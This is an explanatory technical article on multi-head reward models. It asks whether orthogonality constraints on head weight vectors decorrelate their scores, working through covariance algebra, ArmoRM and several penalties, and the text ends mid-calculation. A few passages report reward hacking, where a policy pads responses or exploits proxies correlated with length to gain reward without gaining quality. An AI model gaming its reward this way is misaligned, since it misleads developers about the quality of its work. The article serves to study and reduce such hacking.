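# Orthogonality constraints on multi-head reward models: how they work, what they cost, and whether they decorrelate the heads

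## What is a multi-head reward model, and what does it mean for its heads to be correlated?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human or AI judgements, then use its scores to train another model, usually a chatbot. Most reward models output a single score. A multi-head reward model has several heads, each of which scores a different attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. These scores often rise and fall together, which makes it less useful to have several. One proposed remedy is to force the weight vectors that produce the scores to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another). This remedy is easy to misunderstand because "correlated heads" can refer to the angle between the weight vectors, to the scores themselves, or to the ratings used to train the heads.

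### Training a reward model and using it

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example responses. Second, labellers rank several responses to the same prompt (between four and nine for InstructGPT), and developers use the rankings to train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. Third, developers train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

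The reward model is usually a converted language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and keep the rest, called the backbone. The backbone turns a prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a feature vector $h$ of $d$ numbers (the hidden state at the last token). A reward head then computes the score $r = w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a weight vector of the same length as $h$. Many implementations add a constant to the score, which doesn't affect angles or correlations.

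To get from pairs to scores, most developers use a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the modern form by giving each response a strength $e^{r}$ and setting the probability of preferring one response to its share of the total strength. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ this works out as

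$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices people made, the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

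The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to every score therefore gives an equally good model, so Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

A comparison also records which response won but not why. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as multidimensional but "squashed into one number". In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) worried that a model trained on such data can learn to prefer longer responses merely because they are longer, so they collected a separate rating for each attribute. In the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can then learn by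 regression, minimising the squared difference between its score and the rating.

Whichever way developers train it, the reward model then goes into reinforcement learning. The usual objective for the policy $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy for quality. A policy that gains score without gaining quality is reward hacking, and the most common form in practice, according to Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, is verbosity: answers get longer and look more detailed but are no better.

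### Several heads on one backbone

Extending the model to $k$ attributes takes very little. Developers give each attribute its own weight vector, stack the vectors as the rows of a $k \times d$ head matrix $W$, and compute all the scores at once as $r = Wh$. With a vector $t$ of ratings for each response, the regression loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wh - t \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}\,(w_i \cdot h - t_i)^2 .$$

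If the backbone is frozen (its weights stay fixed while the heads train), the loss splits into $k$ separate regressions because no term contains two weight vectors. Any resemblance between the heads then comes from the features and the ratings. If the backbone also trains, the heads affect one another, but only through $h$.

ArmoRM is a convenient running example because its weights are public. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze a Llama-3 8B model that had already served as a Bradley–Terry reward model and fitted 19 heads on top. The model produces 4,096 features per response, so $W$ is a 19 × 4,096 matrix. Because only $W$ was trained, they could save the features to disk and run ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

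The ratings came from eight datasets, some judged by human annotators and others by GPT-4. The rating scales differed, so the team rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. They gave near-duplicate attributes separate heads, such as HelpSteer's helpfulness and UltraFeedback's helpfulness, because different judges applied different rubrics. No response has all 19 ratings, so the loss leaves out the missing ones.

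Nineteen scores cannot rank two responses, so something has to combine them. ArmoRM uses a gating network, a small neural network that takes the feature vector of the prompt alone and outputs 19 non-negative coefficients $g_i(x)$ that sum to one. The idea is that safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little when it asks for help with algebra. There is one complication. Most of the attribute scores correlate strongly with verbosity, so a non-negative mixture of them would reward length. The final score therefore subtracts some verbosity from each attribute first:

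$$R = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\big),$$

with each $\lambda_i$ set so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with the verbosity score on a reference dataset. The team then trained the gating network on pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving backbone and heads untouched.

ArmoRM's heads have different targets. In another design, also called a multi-head reward model, every head has the *same* target, such as overall preference, and the heads differ only in their random starting points or training data. This is an ensemble, and people use the spread of its scores as a measure of uncertainty. Agreement between attribute heads may be a problem, but ensemble heads are expected to agree wherever the training data settle the answer. A claim about "decorrelating the heads" can therefore make sense for one design and be irrelevant to the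 other. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid that puts one preference head and several attribute heads on a shared backbone and trains them together, with the Bradley–Terry loss for the preference head and squared error for the rest.

### Angles, scores and labels

Take two heads, helpfulness and correctness. There are at least three numbers one might report as their correlation.

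The weight cosine is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors,

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert\,\lVert w_2 \rVert},$$

and it is zero when the vectors are orthogonal. Anyone with the head matrix can compute it without running the model on a single response. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a tool that does this for every pair of reward directions. It labels a pair aligned if the cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if it lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. Those labels are natural names for the geometry, but they invite the reader to draw conclusions about behaviour.

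The score correlation measures how similarly the two heads behave. It is the correlation between $w_1 \cdot h$ and $w_2 \cdot h$ over some set of responses, so it can change with the responses even if the weights don't. Reinforcement learning alters the responses the policy writes, and Chen and colleagues note that the covariance between reward and length can shift constantly during training for that reason. The correlation also depends on whether the set mixes prompts. A head trained with the Bradley–Terry loss has an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so a correlation pooled over many prompts partly reflects those offsets. Correlating scores among responses to the same prompt avoids this.

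The label correlation depends only on the training data. In HelpSteer, the dataset used to train ArmoRM's first five heads, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.85, and in HelpSteer2 it is 0.94. Verbosity correlates much less with helpfulness, at 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Two heads that predicted the HelpSteer2 helpfulness and correctness ratings perfectly would have a score correlation of 0.94 on those responses, so a model that reduced it to zero would be getting at least one of the attributes wrong. It is more reasonable to object to excess correlation, where the scores are more strongly correlated than the ratings.

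The comparison is often impossible. ArmoRM's 19 heads form 171 pairs, and only 30 of those pairs have both heads trained on ratings from the same dataset. For the other 141, such as HelpSteer's coherence and UltraFeedback's honesty, the training data contain no responses with both ratings, so the label correlation can't be computed. Both heads still score every response, so their scores have a correlation, but the training data can't be used to check it.

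### Why people want separable heads

One reason is auditing. In the ArmoRM paper, Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a high score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A developer who could see that split would know the model has a verbosity problem. But if the two scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$, are nearly identical across the responses being scored, then $0.4\,r_1 + 0.6\,r_2$ and $0.6\,r_1 + 0.4\,r_2$ give nearly the same totals and rankings. Preference data then provide little basis for choosing between them, so the split is close to arbitrary even though the total may be fine.

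The attributions can look odd. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the model card for ArmoRM by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, lists the three largest coefficients for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful": code complexity at 0.20, verbosity at −0.11 and instruction-following at 0.08. The code-complexity head presumably measures something more general than its name suggests. The coefficients depend only on the prompt, so an auditor who wants to know what drove a particular response's score has to multiply each coefficient by that response's score on the attribute.

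People also want to re-weight attributes, to make a model care more about safety in one product and more about brevity in another. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *ENCORE*, do something similar with a safety reward model that has a head for each of several rules, using the entropy of the ratings for each rule to guide how the scores combine. Here a little algebra shows the damage. Scale two scores to have variance 1, let their correlation be $\rho$, and combine them as $R = a\,r_1 + b\,r_2$. The covariance between the total and the first attribute is

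$$\mathrm{Cov}(R, r_1) = a + b\rho .$$

When $a = 0$, the total still has covariance $b\rho$ with the first attribute. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $b = 1$, their correlation is 0.8 even though the attribute's weight is zero. To bring it to zero, the developer would have to set $a = -b\rho$, which is why ArmoRM has a negative coefficient on verbosity even though its gating network never outputs negative weights.

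The same arithmetic applies to discarding a head. *ODIN* has two heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, their *sum* has to predict human preferences, and additional loss terms push the length signal into the length head. The developers then keep only the quality head for reinforcement learning. This works to the extent that the quality score no longer correlates with length. If it still does, the policy earns reward for padding, and the length head is no longer there to reveal it. Even removing the length bias completely may not be enough, because other flaws in the reward model can correlate with it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that reducing reliance on a single bias such as length can redirect the policy towards those correlated proxies.

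In all of these uses, the correlation between scores causes the harm, but the two fixes act on the weight vectors. An orthogonality penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as the weight vectors move away from right angles. *ODIN* includes such a penalty between its two heads. An orthogonal parametrisation computes $W$ from free parameters so that its rows are orthogonal for any values of those parameters.

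## Do orthogonal weight vectors give uncorrelated scores?

Orthogonal weight vectors don't generally give uncorrelated scores. Orthogonality depends only on the weights, while the correlation between two scores also depends on how the backbone's features vary across responses. Two orthogonal heads can therefore give almost identical scores, and heads don't need to be close to orthogonal for their scores to be uncorrelated. The derivations below don't come from a published paper unless a source is named, but they use only standard linear algebra and small numbers, so readers can check them by hand.

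### The covariance formula

Take a set of responses with mean feature vector $\mu$. The feature covariance $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top]$ is a $d \times d$ matrix with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere. A score $r_i = w_i \cdot h$ differs from its own mean by $w_i \cdot (h - \mu)$, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[w_i^\top (h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top w_j\big] = w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j .$$

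Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the score correlation:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j}{\sqrt{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i}\,\sqrt{w_j^\top \Sigma\, w_j}} .$$

If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, this is exactly the weight cosine. In other words, the weight cosine is what the score correlation would be if all the features had the same variance and none of them were correlated. (For correlation among responses to the same prompt, subtract each prompt's mean from its feature vectors before computing $\Sigma$.)

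It helps to write both quantities in terms of the eigenvectors $v_m$ of $\Sigma$, also called its principal components, where $\lambda_m$ is the variance of the features along $v_m$:

$$w_i \cdot w_j = \sum_m (w_i \cdot v_m)(w_j \cdot v_m), \qquad w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j = \sum_m \lambda_m\, (w_i \cdot v_m)(w_j \cdot v_m).$$

When two heads are orthogonal, the positive and negative terms of the sum on the left cancel. The sum on the right multiplies each of these terms by a variance, so they need not cancel there. If a few directions have most of the variance, the correlation depends mostly on whether the two heads' weights along those directions have the same or opposite signs.

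Orthogonal heads are certain to have uncorrelated scores in two situations. The first is when at least one of the two heads is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Then $\Sigma w_j = \lambda w_j$, and the covariance is $\lambda\,(w_i \cdot w_j) = 0$. Heads taken from a principal component analysis satisfy this on the data used for the analysis. The second is when $\Sigma$ behaves like a multiple of the identity on the span of the heads, meaning that $u^\top \Sigma v = c\,(u \cdot v)$ for any $u$ and $v$ in that span. This second condition is necessary for *every* orthogonal pair in the span to be uncorrelated. If $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal unit vectors in the span, then $a+b$ and $a-b$ are also orthogonal, and the covariance of their scores is $a^\top \Sigma a - b^\top \Sigma b$, which is zero only if the scores of $a$ and $b$ have equal variance.

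Orthogonal heads can have strongly correlated scores when the features have unequal variances. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 9 and 1, so $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$. The heads $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ are orthogonal, but their scores have covariance $(9-1)/2 = 4$ and variance $(9+1)/2 = 5$ each, so they correlate at 0.8. The heads give the second feature opposite signs, but the first feature supplies 90% of the variance in both scores. Heads with uncorrelated scores can also be far from orthogonal. The scores from $(1,1)$ and $(1,-9)$ have covariance $9 - 9 = 0$, but the cosine between the weight vectors is $-8/\sqrt{164}$, or about −0.62, an angle of almost 129 degrees.

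With more unequal variances the correlation between orthogonal heads can be higher still. A classical result, Wielandt's inequality, puts the maximum at

$$|\rho_{ij}| \le \frac{\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max} + \lambda_{\min}} .$$

The bound is 0.8 for variances of 9 and 1, and 0.98 for variances of 100 and 1. It is probably almost useless in a real reward model. Zhang and colleagues remark that modern backbones typically use more dimensions than the intrinsic rank of the data. Some directions then have hardly any variance, so $\lambda_{\min}$ is close to zero and the bound is close to 1.

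The correlation in the formula also depends on the feature variances, so it can change even when the weights don't. Swapping the variances in the example, so that the first feature has 1 and the second has 9, changes the correlation between the orthogonal heads from 0.8 to −0.8. A policy whose responses change during training could cause a smaller change of the same kind.

### Angles depend on the coordinates of the features

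Suppose the backbone in the example produced a second feature three times as large, and the heads' second weights were a third of their former size. Every score would be the same as before. The angles would not be:

| Heads in the original coordinates | Weight cosine | Weight cosine after tripling the second feature | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −9) | −0.62 | 0 | 0 |

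After the change, both features have variance 9, so the cosine between the weight vectors equals the correlation between the scores. This is a simple case of whitening, a technique used by methods that act directly on the scores.

More generally, replacing $h$ by $Ah$ for any invertible matrix $A$, and each weight vector $w$ by $A^{-\top}w$, leaves the score unchanged, since $(A^{-\top}w)^\top A h = w^\top h$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which common measurements this change preserves. It preserves cosines and orthogonality only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform rescaling. They conclude that a quantity that changes while the model's function stays the same is a property of the parametrisation, not of the model. They accept that the angles in a developer's particular set of weights are a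 fact about that set, but say that anyone claiming more has to show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) gives an example from recommender systems. It studies models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. With one common form of regularisation, which penalises the size of the predictions, one can stretch any dimension of the user vectors and shrink the same dimension of the item vectors without changing the training loss. If the vectors have enough dimensions, one choice of stretching makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, which would suggest that no item resembles any other, although the model still makes the same recommendations.

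Could training on enough data pin the coordinates down? Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a partly reassuring answer for models that turn dot products $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ into probabilities, a family that includes GPT-style language models. Take two such models that assign the same probabilities everywhere. The log-ratio of the probabilities of two outputs is then also the same in both models, which gives one linear equation relating their feature vectors. With $d$ independent equations one can solve for the features and find that $f'(x) = Af(x)$ for some invertible $A$. So the features are determined up to a linear map. But a linear map is precisely what changes angles. (*Identifiability* often means recovering the true factors behind the data. The result of Roeder and colleagues only relates two learned representations to each other,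 as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out.)

A reward model's scores constrain the feature coordinates even less than a language model's word probabilities do. For a classifier with a fixed set of classes, the theorem requires at least $d+1$ outputs, which would be 4,097 for a backbone of ArmoRM's size, but ArmoRM has 19. Two reward models could agree on all 19 scores for every response and still have features that no linear map relates.

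Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, address the same problem by asking which inner product to use. A language model computes next-word probabilities from the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. These probabilities stay the same if an invertible linear map is applied to the word vectors and a compensating map to the context vectors, so training doesn't establish the ordinary dot product as the right measure of angle between concepts. The paper proposes a causal inner product, under which two concepts are orthogonal if either can be changed without changing the other, as with English/French and male/female. Under some assumptions, one such inner product is $u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$, where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary.

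This notion of orthogonality is principled, but it doesn't guarantee uncorrelated scores either. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which French text is disproportionately about men. Language and gender can still vary freely, so they are orthogonal under the causal inner product, but scores for French and male would correlate on that corpus. The correlation between scores depends on a different inner product, $u^\top \Sigma v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features over the responses being scored.

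Critics also doubt how much the causal inner product reveals about concepts. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated a related experiment, which uses the same whitening step, on emotion words and on categories of random objects such as toasters and penguins. Joy and sadness came out close to orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The meaningless categories also came out close to orthogonal, and even an untrained model with random word vectors gave the same results. This objection applies to inferring that attributes are separate because their directions are orthogonal, but not to using $w_i^\top \Sigma w_j$ to calculate a correlation between scores, which can be checked by scoring the responses.

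### A trainable backbone can absorb the constraint

Changing coordinates can make orthogonal heads non-orthogonal, or the other way around. This matters for orthogonality constraints because a backbone that trains along with the heads can change its coordinates.

Start with any reward model whose $k$ weight vectors are linearly independent. The Gram–Schmidt procedure factors its head matrix as $W = LQ$, where the rows of $Q$ are orthonormal (orthogonal and of length 1) and $L$ is an invertible $k \times k$ matrix that records how to mix them to get back $W$. Define a linear map of the features that applies $L$ within the span of the heads and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone:

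$$B = Q^\top L\, Q + (I - Q^\top Q).$$

Since $QQ^\top = I$, we have $QB = LQ = W$. A model with features $Bh$ and head matrix $Q$ therefore has scores $Q(Bh) = Wh$, identical to the original model's on every possible response. Its loss and score correlations are also the same, but the cosine between any two of its head weight vectors is zero.

Suppose two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and the heads are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. The weight cosine and the score correlation are both 0.8. If the backbone instead outputs $h_1$ and $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$ as its two features, the heads $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give the same scores. These heads are orthogonal, but the scores still correlate at 0.8 because the features do.

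Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, use similar algebra on steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Multiplying any set of linearly independent directions by a suitable inverse matrix makes them perpendicular, however closely aligned they were. They build this linear map deliberately, but a backbone trained under an orthogonality constraint could learn one because the training loss rewards accurate scores.

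If the backbone ends in an unconstrained linear layer, it can implement $B$ exactly by multiplying that layer's weights by $B$. The constrained model can then produce any set of scores that the unconstrained model can. The constraint may still affect which scores training finds, since gradient descent will follow a different path, but this has to be tested by experiment.

However, developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the loss. The models with head matrices $W$ and $Q$ have equal prediction error but different weights, so weight decay can favour one of them. Steck and colleagues found the same effect in their recommender models, where the cosines became unique when the regularisation penalised the user and item vectors separately. They left open whether the unique values were any more meaningful.

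*The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) analyses regression heads on an idealised network whose features can take any values, with penalties on the size of both the features and the head weights. If the labels are uncorrelated, the best weight vectors are orthogonal without any constraint. If the labels are correlated, the solution has $WW^\top$ proportional to $S^{1/2}$ minus a multiple of the identity, where $W$ is the matrix of head weights and $S$ is the label covariance. For two labels with equal variances and a correlation of 0.94, the value for helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, very light penalties give a weight cosine of about 0.70, while the scores reproduce the labels and so correlate at 0.94. So even in this idealised setting, where the angles between weight vectors do reflect the labels, their cosines don't equal the correlations.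 Forcing the vectors to be orthogonal would give nearly the same scores with a somewhat larger weight penalty.

The final normalisation layer in Llama backbones, including ArmoRM's, is also a complication. It rescales each feature vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each feature by its own learned gain. The backbone can't apply a general $B$ after the rescaling, and applying it before would change the lengths being rescaled, so the exact construction no longer works. In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, a reply to Steck and colleagues, Bouhsine (2026) similarly argues that constraining recommender vectors to length 1 during training removes the freedom to stretch dimensions, but normalising them afterwards doesn't.

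This is less of an obstacle than it looks, for two reasons. First, the learned gains can still rescale individual features, and rescaling alone was enough to change the angles in the table above. Second, 19 orthonormal heads fix only 19 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the backbone can use the others to bring each vector up to the required length. Nineteen scores between 0 and 1 have a combined length of at most $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$, well below the required $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ (with all gains at 1). A flexible enough backbone could therefore produce the same scores from orthogonal heads, though it would need a nonlinear transformation to do so.

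Normalising the feature vectors to unit length does not make $\Sigma$ proportional to the identity either. Suppose the feature vector is $(\pm 3, \pm 1)/\sqrt{10}$, with all four sign combinations equally likely. Every vector has length 1, but the two features have variances 0.9 and 0.1, so the scores from the orthogonal heads $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ again have a correlation of 0.8.

### With a frozen backbone the constraint usually changes the scores

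When the backbone is frozen, as in ArmoRM, the features can't adapt to an orthogonality constraint, so the constraint restricts the scores, which can help or hurt.

If the two features are again uncorrelated with variance 1, and the labels are exactly $h_1$ and $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$, which correlate at 0.8, unconstrained heads fit the labels perfectly. The orthogonal heads with the smallest total squared error are $(0.8, -0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.8)$. Their scores are uncorrelated, as intended, but each head leaves 20% of the variance in its label unexplained. For two labels of equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the unexplained share for each head is $(1 - \sqrt{1-\rho^2})/2$, which is 33% at $\rho = 0.94$.

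That is the favourable case, because with equal variances the constraint at least removes the correlation. With variances of 9 and 1, it can create one. For example, the heads $(1,1)$ and $(1,-9)$ have uncorrelated scores, but replacing $(1,-9)$ with $(1,-1)$ to satisfy the constraint raises the correlation from zero to 0.8.

Frozen heads can also satisfy the constraint without changing the correlation between their scores on the training data. For example, the heads $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ have a cosine of 0.8, but if a third feature is constant across the training responses, they can be replaced with $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0.6, -0.8)$, which are orthogonal. The extra weights only add a constant to each score, so the correlation does not change. With $k$ heads, $k-1$ constant directions are enough. The added parts need to have the matrix of dot products $cI - WW^\top$, which has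 rank at most $k-1$ if $c$ is the largest eigenvalue of $WW^\top$. Real features may have few directions that are exactly constant, but nearly constant ones would have almost the same effect. The extra weights could even be harmful, because if a policy later writes responses that change the third feature, the two scores will shift in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to either attribute.

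### Least-squares heads reproduce the correlation in the labels

What correlation should one expect from heads trained in the ordinary way? For linear regression on frozen features there is an exact answer. Subtract the means from features and labels, and let $c_i = \mathbb{E}[h\,t_i]$ be the covariance of the features with label $t_i$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the weights that minimise the squared error are $w_i = \Sigma^{-1}c_i$, and the covariance formula gives

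$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j) = c_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} c_j .$$

The errors $e_i = t_i - r_i$ are uncorrelated with every feature, since otherwise a different weight vector would fit better. They are therefore uncorrelated with every score as well, and the label covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(t_i, t_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j) + \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j).$$

So on the data used for the fit, the heads reproduce the covariance of the labels, less whatever the features can't express. If the features can express the labels completely, the score correlation *equals* the label correlation. The angles don't enter into it. They come from a separate calculation, $w_i \cdot w_j = c_i^\top \Sigma^{-2} c_j$, which can be zero when the correlation is high or far from zero when there is no correlation. (With variances of 9 and 1, labels equal to $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$ correlate at 0.8 and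 yield orthogonal heads.)

The split also shows where excess correlation can come from. Suppose two labels have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5, the features explain 60% of each label's variance, and the errors are uncorrelated. The score covariance is still 0.5, but the score variances are only 0.6, so the scores correlate at $0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$. This is harmless if the unexplained 40% is annotator noise, because the underlying qualities then really do correlate at 0.83. But if the unexplained part contains what distinguishes the two attributes, the heads have lost that distinction, and rotating the weight vectors will not recover it because the features lack the information. A developer can't tell from the correlation alone which of these has happened.

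Noise can also make labels more strongly correlated than the true scores behind them. Zhang and colleagues model each label as a true score plus noise, and assume that the noise in the overall preference is positively correlated with the noise in each attribute rating. An annotator in a generous mood who marks everything up would produce this kind of noise. Heads that matched the label correlation exactly would then be too strongly correlated.

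### How close to orthogonal are random vectors?

A weight cosine near zero sounds like evidence that training has separated two attributes, but in a high-dimensional space it is what one gets by chance. The cosine between two independent random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, as Golechha and colleagues show in their critique. For large $d$ the distribution is close to normal, which makes the average absolute cosine about

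$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos(w_i, w_j)| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} .$$

At $d = 4096$, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of $1/64$, or 0.016, and an average absolute value of 0.012. Among the 171 pairs that 19 random vectors form, the largest absolute cosine would typically be about 0.045. These figures are the baseline for judging the angles measured in a model like ArmoRM. A cosine of 0.1 is less than six degrees from perpendicular, but it is more than six standard deviations from zero. The cutoff of 0.2 in Nadaf's reward-lens is almost 13 standard deviations from zero.

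Random heads also show how little near-orthogonality says about scores. Their score correlations have a mean of about zero too, but the spread depends on $\Sigma$. It is roughly $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_m \lambda_m\big)^2}{\sum_m \lambda_m^2}$$

is the effective number of dimensions over which the features spread their variance. If all 4,096 directions had equal variance, $d_{\text{eff}}$ would be 4,096 and random heads would have almost uncorrelated scores. If the variance were concentrated so that $d_{\text{eff}}$ was 25, the standard deviation of the score correlation would be about 0.2, and correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 between heads with random weights would be unremarkable. The weight cosines would be the same in both cases.

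## How does an orthogonality penalty work?

To apply an orthogonality penalty, developers compute a function $R(W)$ of the head matrix, multiply it by a strength $\lambda$ and add it to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{scores}} + \lambda R(W).$$

Each gradient step then moves the weight vectors partly towards more accurate scores and partly towards right angles with each other. The penalty adds little compute and usually brings the cosines close to zero, though rarely exactly to zero. $R(W)$ doesn't depend on the responses, so any change in the correlation between the heads' scores is a side effect.

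### Five penalties

The simplest penalty is the absolute inner product of two heads, which *ODIN* applies to its quality and length heads:

$$R_{\text{abs}} = \lvert w_1 \cdot w_2 \rvert .$$

With more heads, one can sum this over all pairs.

The most common penalty uses the $k \times k$ matrix $WW^\top$, which has the squared length of each weight vector on its diagonal and the inner products everywhere else. It equals the identity exactly when the vectors are orthonormal. The soft constraint adds up the squared differences:

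$$R_{\text{soft}} = \lVert WW^\top - I \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 - 1\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 .$$

Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues (2016), in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations*, keep only the angles, by penalising squared cosines:

$$R_{\cos} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos^2(w_i, w_j).$$

Two more come from Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors, and they approximate it with the largest entry of $WW^\top - I$. Their spectral restricted isometry penalty (SRIP) uses the largest absolute eigenvalue of the same matrix:

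$$R_{\text{MC}} = \max_{i,j} \big\lvert (WW^\top - I)_{ij} \big\rvert, \qquad R_{\text{SRIP}} = \max_m \lvert \sigma_m^2 - 1 \rvert ,$$

where $\sigma_m$ are the singular values of $W$. The soft constraint is $\sum_m (\sigma_m^2 - 1)^2$ in the same notation, as *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) shows, so it adds up deviations where SRIP takes only the largest.

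The choice matters more as the number of heads grows. For example, 19 heads of length 1 could have one pair with a cosine of 0.6 and every other pair orthogonal, or they could have a cosine of 0.1 between every pair.

| Penalty | One pair at 0.6 | Every pair at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute inner products, summed over pairs | 0.6 | 17.1 |
| Soft constraint | 0.72 | 3.42 |
| Squared cosines | 0.36 | 1.71 |
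| Mutual coherence | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| SRIP | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Mutual coherence is the only penalty that is higher for the single bad pair. Its gradient is non-zero only for the largest entry, so with 171 pairs, most heads get no correction at a given step.

### One gradient step by hand

To find the gradient of the soft constraint, write $E = WW^\top - I$, so that $R_{\text{soft}} = \mathrm{tr}(E^2)$. A small change $dW$ changes $E$ by $dW\,W^\top + W\,dW^\top$. Since $E$ is symmetric, both terms contribute equally, and

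$$dR_{\text{soft}} = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(E\,dE) = 4\,\mathrm{tr}\big((EW)^\top dW\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla R_{\text{soft}} = 4(WW^\top - I)W .$$

The penalty's gradient with respect to a single head's weight vector $w_i$ is $4(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 - 1)\,w_i + 4\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,w_j$. In a gradient descent step, the first term pushes the length of $w_i$ toward 1, and the second subtracts a multiple of each other head's vector $w_j$, in proportion to the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$.

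Suppose the heads are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which both have length 1 and have a cosine of 0.6. Then

$$4(WW^\top - I)W = 4\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & 1.92 \\ 2.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

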